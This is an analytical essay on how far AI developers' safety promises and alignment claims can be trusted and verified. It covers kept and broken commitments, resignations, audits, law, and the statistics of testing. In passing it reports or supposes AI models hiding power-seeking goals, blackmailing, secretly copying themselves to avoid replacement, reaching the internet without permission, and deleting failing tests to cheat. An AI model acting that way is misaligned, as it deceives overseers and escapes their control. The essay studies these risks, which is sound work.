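Anthropic changed its rules at an awkward time. On February 10, it acknowledged in its policy log that it was getting harder to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. If Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had dealt with the most pressing risks from misaligned models. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement to make the case. In the meantime it had voluntarily published a sabotage report on Opus 4.6,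 so the public lost less than the rule change suggests. Similarly, in May 2025, the month it put its next level of security into effect, Anthropic exempted sophisticated insiders from the threats that level had to withstand.

Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but came to think that admitting the limits was better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also mention Anthropic's argument that the old rules gave it a reason not to admit when a model had crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many other close observers see a broken commitment, and that some have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. That conclusion goes too far, since Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. But a promise that a company can revise when it becomes burdensome mostly describes the company's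 current plans.

Other developers have done much the same. In its July index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. The institute isn't neutral, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk. But OpenAI's own safety framework confirms its change. In April 2025 the company added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

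### Promises that developers kept

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It delivered the first with Opus 4.6. Its rewritten policy requires a risk report every three to six months, and it published one in February and another in August. In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, which led to METR's arrangement in October. Keeping that promise was risky for Anthropic because it gave outsiders a good chance of finding something embarrassing.

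In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met two of its new safety goals, which were to launch some ambitious security research projects and to write an internal report. These successes mean less than others because Anthropic set the goals and graded its own progress, and because launching a project is much easier than getting results from it.

Anthropic has also reported its own lapses. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full capabilities. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, then extended the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, but relaxing the deadline after missing it will also leave the company with fewer lapses to report.

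Keeping easy promises is weak evidence of reliability because almost everyone keeps them. Suppose a reliable developer keeps 95% of its easy promises and 90% of its hard ones, while an unreliable developer keeps 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. A reader who is initially 50% confident that a developer is reliable should become about 63% confident after seeing it keep ten easy promises. If the same reader, again starting at 50%, instead saw the developer keep a single hard promise, their confidence should rise to 75%, and if they saw it break one, their confidence should fall to about 13%.

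### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has paused training twice, despite having weakened its promise to do so. On August 18, 2026, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, in the training and evaluation of the company's most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

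These pauses put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because rivals could keep training while its best models did not advance. They are therefore better evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously than a statement that safety comes first. OpenAI also changed its practices afterward. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

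Still, the pauses together lasted less than four weeks, and OpenAI had self-interested reasons for the second one. Any company whose model reaches the internet without permission has to find out how it did so before carrying on, and after the attack on Hugging Face another break-in would have been very damaging. Anthropic's old commitment was meant for a harder test, which is stopping a model that has caused no incident because the evidence for its safety is too weak.

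### Scoring every signatory

Individual cases can mislead because critics pick the failures and companies pick the successes. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that eventually signed the White House commitments. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators and gave each company a point for every indicator it had met, based on what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

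The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77%, Microsoft with 73%, and Amazon and Meta with 67% each. Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17%, and 11 of them scored zero.

A missing point means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment. Companies may also have good reasons not to describe their security. A company could also get a point without keeping the spirit of a commitment. For example, companies that made no audio or images could get full marks for watermarking them. OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research even though it disbanded the Superalignment team in the final year the study covered. It did not get the point for empowering its trust and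 safety teams. The 20% pledge was a separate promise, so breaking it did not directly lower OpenAI's ranking.

In the more demanding Seoul commitments of May 2024, companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, examined the 16 original signatories that February and found that most, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. xAI had published a draft and said it would finish the framework within three months, but took until August.

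By November 2025, eight of the then 20 signatories had still not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) gave low scores to 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They concluded that vague wording makes it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell afterward whether it kept its commitments. A company can hardly break a promise of "appropriate" safeguards, so a record of keeping that promise means little.

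### Hubinger's essay

Employees of AI developers see unpublished evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* for colleagues in 2025 and adapted it for the public about a month later. He considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried, because he thinks developers have not yet encountered the hard parts of the problem.

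One hard part, which Leike also describes, is supervising models whose work is too complex for people to judge. The other is making sure a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it also behaves well where nobody can check. In early 2024, Hubinger gave three ways this could go catastrophically wrong, with a probability for each:

- Learning to predict text might by itself produce a misaligned model. Hubinger put this at 5–10% and has since lowered it to 1–5%.
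- Reinforcement learning might bring out a misaligned character that the model had learned to imitate (10–15%). This has happened, but so far the bad characters have been easy to spot. Hubinger expects more capable models to imitate more convincing ones.
- Training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, might produce a model that seeks power and hides its goals so that training won't change them (20–25%). Hubinger considers this the most worrying possibility and thinks developers have barely begun the kind of training that would test it.

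Leike, who gave feedback on the essay, published his more optimistic one in January. Both think that current models behave fairly well and that the hard part lies ahead, and both want models to do much of the remaining research. But Hubinger doesn't think people can leave the hard problems to those models, because the models must be aligned before anyone can trust their research, and a race may leave too little time to hand the work over at the end.

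Readers should therefore be fairly confident about what Hubinger and Leike agree on, but much less confident about the future. Better audit scores won't settle their disagreement, because Hubinger already accepts that today's models score well.

Hubinger was blunter in September 2026, when he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that work toward one was not clearly on track. Five months earlier, Anthropic had written that it believed it had an achievable path to keeping risks low. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, since Hubinger was writing about systems far beyond today's, but the company's was much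 more reassuring.

Hubinger's statement went against his employer's interest and came about two months before a record share sale, which makes it more credible as an account of what he believes. The probability he gave is still a personal judgment, not a measurement.

### Two resignations

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, left the company in May 2024, days after Sutskever did. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes short of computing power. Five of Kahn's sources supported this account. Goldman (2024) reports that Leike also told OpenAI's remaining staff he was counting on them to change the culture.

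Leike joined Anthropic the same month, so his criticism helped his next employer, but other people confirmed the part that could be checked. He later praised the alignment of Anthropic's models while working there. His frankness about OpenAI is some reason to think he would speak up again, although he criticized OpenAI publicly only after resigning.

Several colleagues left OpenAI around the same time. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI" (AI about as capable as people in all areas). Fortune (2024) listed eight more departures that August, including the co-founder John Schulman. But Schulman, who also went to Anthropic, said publicly that a lack of support for alignment research was not why he was leaving, and that OpenAI's leaders were committed to that research. A count of departures is therefore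 poor evidence without the reasons for them.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of behaving irresponsibly and, as Stanciuc reports, of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, not on alignment. Hubinger made his remarks in reply to this resignation, and began by saying that Coxon was correct.

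Coxon made a narrower accusation than the headlines suggested. He told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners." He also thought that excessive fear of OpenAI and China helped staff justify pressing on. His testimony is good evidence that people inside the companies take the danger seriously, but weak evidence of misconduct, since he reported none.

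Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticized both companies.

News coverage can also overstate a departing employee's role. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic, citing safety concerns and conflicts over values. NDTV's headline was *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'*, but its article explains that he led the safeguards research team.

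### What bends testimony

Owning shares gives current staff a reason to reassure the public. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to Nolan, and had fallen closer to $1 trillion nine days later. An employee with shares in such a company can lose a lot of money when the public loses confidence in it. Loyalty has a similar effect, since few people want to embarrass colleagues they like or damage a project they believe in.

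Former staff have biases too. Someone who lost an argument or was refused chips may remember the company as worse than it was. Some join competitors or become campaigners. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an organization that sets safety standards, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed." He was describing other people's opinions, and the remark includes no evidence about what Anthropic did.

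Even honest testimony can mislead, because worried people are more likely to leave. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees are seriously worried about its safety work, and in one year 30% of the worried employees and 5% of the others leave. Of the 125 who leave, 90 (72%) are worried, compared with 24% of those who stay. An outsider who listens only to former staff will greatly overestimate how many of the original 1,000 were worried, and one who listens only to current staff will underestimate that number.

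Contracts can silence former staff. Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements not to criticize it. Employees who refused to sign, broke the agreement, or even admitted that it existed could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, expecting to lose shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

After Vox exposed the terms, Sam Altman wrote that he was "genuinely embarrassed," had not known about the provision, and had never taken back anyone's shares. Vox then reported that Altman had signed company documents containing such provisions. That makes it harder to believe he didn't know, but chief executives do sign documents they haven't read closely. Altman also promised to fix the paperwork. He kept that promise, though under heavy public pressure, and OpenAI released most former employees from the terms later that month.

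Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but complained that the company actively enforces a non-disparagement agreement. In March 2025, Meta won an arbitration order that stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her critical memoir. The book isn't about alignment, but the order would probably make an alignment researcher at Meta more wary of criticizing the company publicly.

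Silence from people bound by such terms is almost no evidence of whether a company is safe, so any lack of public complaints from OpenAI staff before May 2024 doesn't show that they had no concerns.

### Whistleblower protection

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from punishing some employees for telling the authorities, or a manager with power to act, about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep anyone who uses it informed.

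The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which might exclude a pretraining researcher like Coxon. It applies to reports made to officials and managers, not to posts on social media. In the European Union, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had legal protection since August 2026, and the EU's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025.

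Neither law does much for someone who complains that a company is moving too fast, because moving too fast is usually legal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in an open letter in June 2024. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns about risk with the public, as long as the staff protected trade secrets.

Anthropic lets staff report possible violations of its scaling policy anonymously and forbids retaliation. In March 2026, it published an update that also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation. Such a policy is hard to judge without knowing how many people used it and what happened to them.

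Some evidence suggests that employees use official channels. In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected such disclosures. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, said he had received a warning for sending the board a memo about poor security and that the memo was part of why he was fired. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

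Better figures should come from California, where SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish anonymized information about employees' reports every year from 2027.

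## Which claims outsiders can check

Whether outsiders can test a claim depends more on what they would need to test it than on the kind of claim it is. For example, anyone can compare dates to see whether a company published a report when it promised to, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it kept a promise about how it divides up its computing power.

Outsiders can check some claims with just a public document or access to the model. Checking others requires the developer's own test materials or private records. A few claims concern events that haven't happened yet, so nobody can check them today. The examples below are real claims, ordered from easiest to hardest to check.

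| Claim | Kind | Available check | Who can do it | What would still be unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will publish a risk report every three to six months | Promise | Look at the dates of the reports | Anyone | Whether the reports are any good |
| Agentic misalignment fell to "essentially 0" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Measurement | Run public blackmail tests on the model | Anyone who pays for access, while the model remains available | Rare failures, and behavior in situations the tests leave out |
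| Internal readings tied Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a choice in 43% of audit transcripts | Measurement | Rerun the audit with the private scenarios and the readings | Anthropic, or reviewers it admits | How the awareness changed the model's behavior |
| Claude Opus 4.8 has replaced Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's main system for reviewing model activity | Internal fact | Inspect the system and its logs | Reviewers with inside access | How much bad behavior it misses |
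| Anthropic doesn't train its models on its alignment audits | Method | Search the training data and question staff | Reviewers with inside access | How far audit results shaped training indirectly |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low" | Verdict | Examine the argument and gather independent evidence | Reviewers with inside access; other readers can test only the published reasoning | The actual risk |
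| Claude Mythos Preview showed no evidence of coherent misaligned goals | Verdict | Search its behavior and internal activity | Reviewers with inside access | Whether it had goals that the search missed |
| Anthropic has an achievable path to keeping risks low | Forecast | Wait | Nobody yet | Whether a good outcome came from the plan or from luck |

Unfortunately, the claims that are easiest for outsiders to check tend to matter least. Outsiders can confirm that a company publishes on schedule, but it can do so for years without anyone learning whether its models are safe. Most people would be satisfied if they knew for certain that the risk was low, but that claim is harder to check.

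Precision helps outsiders check a claim only if they have the materials needed to test it. The 43% figure is as exact as any claim in the table, but outsiders can't reproduce it.

### Why released models are easier to check

People who want to prove a developer wrong can get access to a released model. They can run the same test hundreds of times, change one detail and run it again, then publish any conflicting results for others to reproduce.

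Training usually happens once, in private, at a cost few outsiders could match. To check a claim about it, a reviewer has to read the developer's own records and question the people who did the work. This is how METR got Anthropic to correct an answer about training, but only because METR asked for details. Claims about internal use have the same problem, and the facts also change quickly, since a company can replace a monitor or loosen a filter the day after a reviewer leaves.

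Checking that a model has no hidden goals is even harder, because failing to find one doesn't prove that none exist. An unsuccessful search is more reassuring if the method usually finds hidden goals when they are present, but nobody knows how often it finds goals that arise by accident in training. Anthropic's exercises with deliberately misaligned models give some idea, but planted behavior may be easier to find than behavior that arises by accident. Future systems can't be searched yet, so claims about them rest on evidence from today's models, and people disagree about how far that evidence applies.

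Even a score that anyone can reproduce may measure the wrong thing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticize tests that describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. In one widely cited test, a model told that it is babysitting must choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something potentially lethal, a choice that a modern model would be unlikely to get wrong.

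They also give an example closer to real work. A model answering a questionnaire might read that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then be asked whether it would. An agent working in an office would see colleagues arranging lunch, a fire safety policy, and a cheerful email about upgrading to a new model. It would have to work out that it was about to be replaced and that it could do something about it.

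A reader who treats the questionnaire as a safety test has to assume that a model's answers predict what it does when it has tools, and that its behavior in the tested situations carries over to others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that their evidence against the first assumption is preliminary.

### Four levels of audit

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and many coauthors published the most detailed proposal for checking claims that depend on private records. Under it, outsiders would conduct frontier AI audits, using non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and judging its practices against relevant standards.

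Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one model can still mislead. Auditors may study a well-guarded public product while a riskier version runs inside the company with fewer restrictions. Or the company may give the model a new tool a week later, and the findings would no longer apply.

Each audit would carry an assurance level, a grade for how much confidence it supports and how far it relies on the developer's word.

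| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they still take on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, its written reasoning, and a little private information | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Internal safety documents, samples of training logs, records of computing use, and staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
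| 3, high | Years | All models and training data, and major decisions as the company makes them | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

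At level 1, auditors can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. At level 2, they rerun some of the company's own tests, so they can also catch sloppy work and much of the cherry-picking that outside readers can only suspect. Auditors need level 3 or 4 to catch a company that deliberately lies to them.

In January, Brundage and colleagues put the best current practice at level 1 and counted METR's first review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the earliest examples. They recommended level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 soon for the leading ones. METR has had staff working inside Anthropic since October, which probably gives it the access that level 2 requires and some of the access that level 3 requires. But this arrangement involves only one evaluator and one company, and Anthropic can end it.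 The six-day investigation at OpenAI was much too short for level 2.

The top two levels aren't yet feasible, for three main reasons. Auditors would have to be confident that nobody was withholding anything important, even though an employee can switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry a model out on a USB stick. They would also need to account for nearly all of the company's computing power to rule out a secret training run. Finally, the methods for proving what a chip has been doing are immature.

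Outsiders would also need to see a developer's most valuable secrets without putting them at risk. In principle, cryptography lets a developer prove a statement about its model without revealing the model, but this still takes too much computation to be practical for large models. Trials of a related approach, in which neither side sees the other's secrets, have covered only small models that weren't in commercial use.

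Finally, audit findings go out of date so quickly that someone would have to monitor the company continuously. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year if serious investment began soon, but they labeled both dates uncertain.

Even a perfect audit couldn't settle the hardest claims. At level 3, one remaining uncertainty is whether the best available alignment techniques have unknown weaknesses. Auditors can confirm that a company searched honestly for hidden goals, but current science limits what that search can find.

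### Objections to auditing

Of the objections to audits, cost is the easiest to answer, at least for the largest companies. Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain, but $5 million a year for audits would be about 0.006% of what Anthropic raised in its share sale. Senior staff time and any delay to a release would probably cost more. Brundage and colleagues suggest cheaper audits where a mistake would do less harm, and expect automation to reduce some of the expense. They also want nearly every frontier developer to take part, because otherwise careless companies would save money by skipping the audits their careful rivals pay for.

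Secrecy is a bigger problem, because an auditor who works for several developers could leak one company's methods to another, or be hacked. The proposed remedies come from other industries. Auditors could work on the company's premises or computers, and different people could examine different secrets. The company would publish a summary, and the auditors would attest that it was fair. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors do. These measures would protect the company well, but the public would still have to trust the auditors about the evidence that stayed secret.

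The proposal is weakest on who pays the auditors. Brundage and colleagues warn against auditors depending on a few large clients, citing Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed in accounting scandals that their auditors had failed to prevent. They would forbid fees that depend on the result, bar lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, and limit how much of an audit firm's income comes from one client. The usual limit in other fields is 10% or 15%, which they concede may be impractical with so few frontier developers. They also concede that, under any fee rules, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. They call for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors, with progress by the end of 2026. METR's experience suggests that money is only part of the problem, since evaluators also depend on companies for access.

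Audits can also become box-ticking, with companies learning to satisfy a checklist that falls years behind the technology. Brundage and colleagues would keep an audit's goals fixed but let auditors choose and change their tests. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the one the US set up for accountants after Enron. The new body could have a second team repeat an audit and take away an auditor's accreditation. They admit that financial auditing still has trouble with conflicts of interest and empty procedure, even after those reforms.

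Auditors also need a standard to check companies against. Existing laws mostly require companies to have a safety policy but set few rules about what it must contain. If a policy is vague enough, an auditor could truthfully certify that the company had followed it, whatever the company did.

Some of the coauthors are employed by organizations that could gain work or influence if audits became standard, including METR, Apollo Research, the testing company UL Solutions and an insurer of AI risks.

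### What the law adds

Laws can penalize false statements and let officials inspect private records. The main laws differ considerably in which statements they cover.

| Law | Statements it reaches | Who can look behind them | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Statements about catastrophic risk, and about following the company's own safety framework | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
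| New York's RAISE Act | Safety disclosures by large developers | State attorney general and a new oversight office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Information that developers give the European Commission | The Commission and experts it appoints | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2026 |
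| US securities law | Anything important to investors | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC); shareholders who sue | No single cap; damages depend on investors' losses | In force |
| Proposed US FRONTIER Act | Reports published when a model comes out | Auditors, licensed verifiers and federal officials | $1 million per violation per day | A bill in Congress |

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* forbids a frontier developer to make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. The rule therefore covers Anthropic's statement that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is "low". It probably doesn't cover statements that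 Claude is the company's best-aligned model or rarely cheats at programming, though ordinary laws against deceptive advertising may apply to those.

According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, amendments exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The exemption means that a sincere but mistaken verdict is legal if the company had reasonable grounds for it. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that companies will now find it safer to say nothing about catastrophic risk. The exemption should reduce that fear, and companies can't stay completely silent because the law requires some disclosures.

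The fine in the Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) applies only to large developers. For a company of Anthropic's size, the publicity from a violation would hurt far more than a $1 million fine. Outsiders also won't see much of what the state learns, because *SB 53* exempts reports about safety incidents and the risks of internal use from public records law.

An early complaint shows how hard SB 53 may be to enforce. In February 2026, *Fortune* reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. No penalty appears to have followed.

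New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The act has not yet taken effect. Its most useful addition may be the oversight office, which will be part of the state's financial regulator and publish yearly reports.

The European Commission has the strongest powers to find out whether a developer is telling the truth. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a developer that gives it incorrect or misleading information. But those powers concern what the company tells the Commission, so an exaggerated blog post would matter only if the company repeated the exaggeration to officials. The Commission had not announced a fine under these powers by early December 2026, four months after it gained them.

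Under US securities law, a company can be liable for an important false statement in a prospectus even if nobody intended to deceive. For most other statements, investors who sue for fraud have to show intent or recklessness. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a prospectus can create liability if the company doesn't hold it, or if omitting facts about its basis makes it misleading. A company could therefore be liable if its prospectus said it believed its models were safe but left out that it had skipped the relevant tests.

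The law usually protects a company's forecasts if they come with suitable warnings, but it doesn't protect forecasts made in an initial public offering. Shareholders who sue can also make internal emails and test results public, which few other outsiders can do, but they usually have to persuade a judge that they have a case before they see any. The SEC can demand records sooner, but its early cases over AI claims were much simpler than a dispute about alignment would be. In March 2024, for example, two investment advisers paid a total of $400,000 for falsely claiming to use AI in their work.

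The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Democratic support, comes closest to what Brundage and his coauthors want. It would prohibit developers from knowingly making an inaccurate statement, or conveying a false impression, in the report that accompanies a new model. True results can convey a false impression, so the bill might also prohibit selective reporting, but only on subjects the report must cover, such as tests for catastrophic risk. Like California's law, it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

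Large developers would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework was good enough. The verifier would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company couldn't ask it to soften the report before the government saw it. The verifier would have a strong reason to be strict, because it could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice. But the developer would still choose its auditor and verifier, and could redact the auditor's report before publishing it.

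In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) support the bill, arguing that the public learned of the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes independent verifiers. The argument fits Anthropic better than OpenAI, since Hugging Face had already reported the attack on its own systems. But a duty to report incidents wouldn't have solved Anthropic's problem, because the bill gives developers 72 hours from when they learn of a serious incident, and Anthropic didn't notice its break-ins until it searched its records months later. A verifier with access to those records might have found them earlier.

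BillTrack50 describes the bill as overriding state laws that impose new duties on developers about risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. It could therefore replace parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which is a drawback for people who support those laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also warned that an earlier draft of federal legislation, from June, could override three state laws on frontier developers.

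LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in a House committee in September. Saxena (2026) reported that month in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Congress was still arguing over a national rulebook at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

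### Making "almost never cheats" testable

Suppose a developer announces that "our model almost never cheats." Nobody can test this as it stands, because it doesn't specify which model, at what, or how often "almost never" is. To make it testable, the developer would have to publish:

- **The model version and settings.** A tester needs the exact dated version, the standing instructions, and the tools the model had.
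- **The tasks.** A model may be honest on short programming exercises and cheat on long research projects. The developer should publish the tasks, or at least explain how it chose them and give outside testers a sample.
- **The definition of cheating.** Deleting a failing test clearly counts. Looking up a published solution might not, unless the instructions forbade it.
- **The method of detection.** People or a judge model have to spot the cheating, and the developer should report how many known cases they miss.
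- **The number of runs.** The developer should count every run, including any from earlier rounds of testing that it would rather forget.
- **The raw results.** With the full transcripts, outsiders can decide for themselves whether the developer classified the doubtful cases fairly.

Now suppose the developer has done all this and reports no cheating in 300 independent runs. If the model cheats with probability *p* on each run, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

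(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The developer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the model cheats on no more than about 1% of tasks like those it tested. To lower that limit to 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 runs without cheating.

The 1% upper bound assumes that the 300 runs are independent. If they were really 25 tasks repeated 12 times each, and the model always behaved the same way on a given task, the repeats would add no information. The bound from 25 tasks with no detected cheating is about 11%. Imperfect detection matters less. If the judge catches only 80% of cheating, the bound for 300 independent runs rises from 1% to about 1.2%.

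More runs of the same tasks do not show how a model behaves on other kinds of work. If all 300 tasks were short programming exercises, the 1% bound does not cover week-long research projects, or cases where the model has detected that nobody is checking.

Outsiders can also show when the detailed version of the claim is wrong. Suppose an outsider runs the same version of the model 300 times on fresh tasks of the same kind and finds nine cases of cheating. If the true rate were the same in both sets of runs, all nine cases would fall in the outsider's set only about once in 500 times. Either the two tests differed in some way, which the published details should help to identify, or the developer's result was wrong. The same nine cases would not disprove the original slogan, because the developer could reply that 3% is "almost never."
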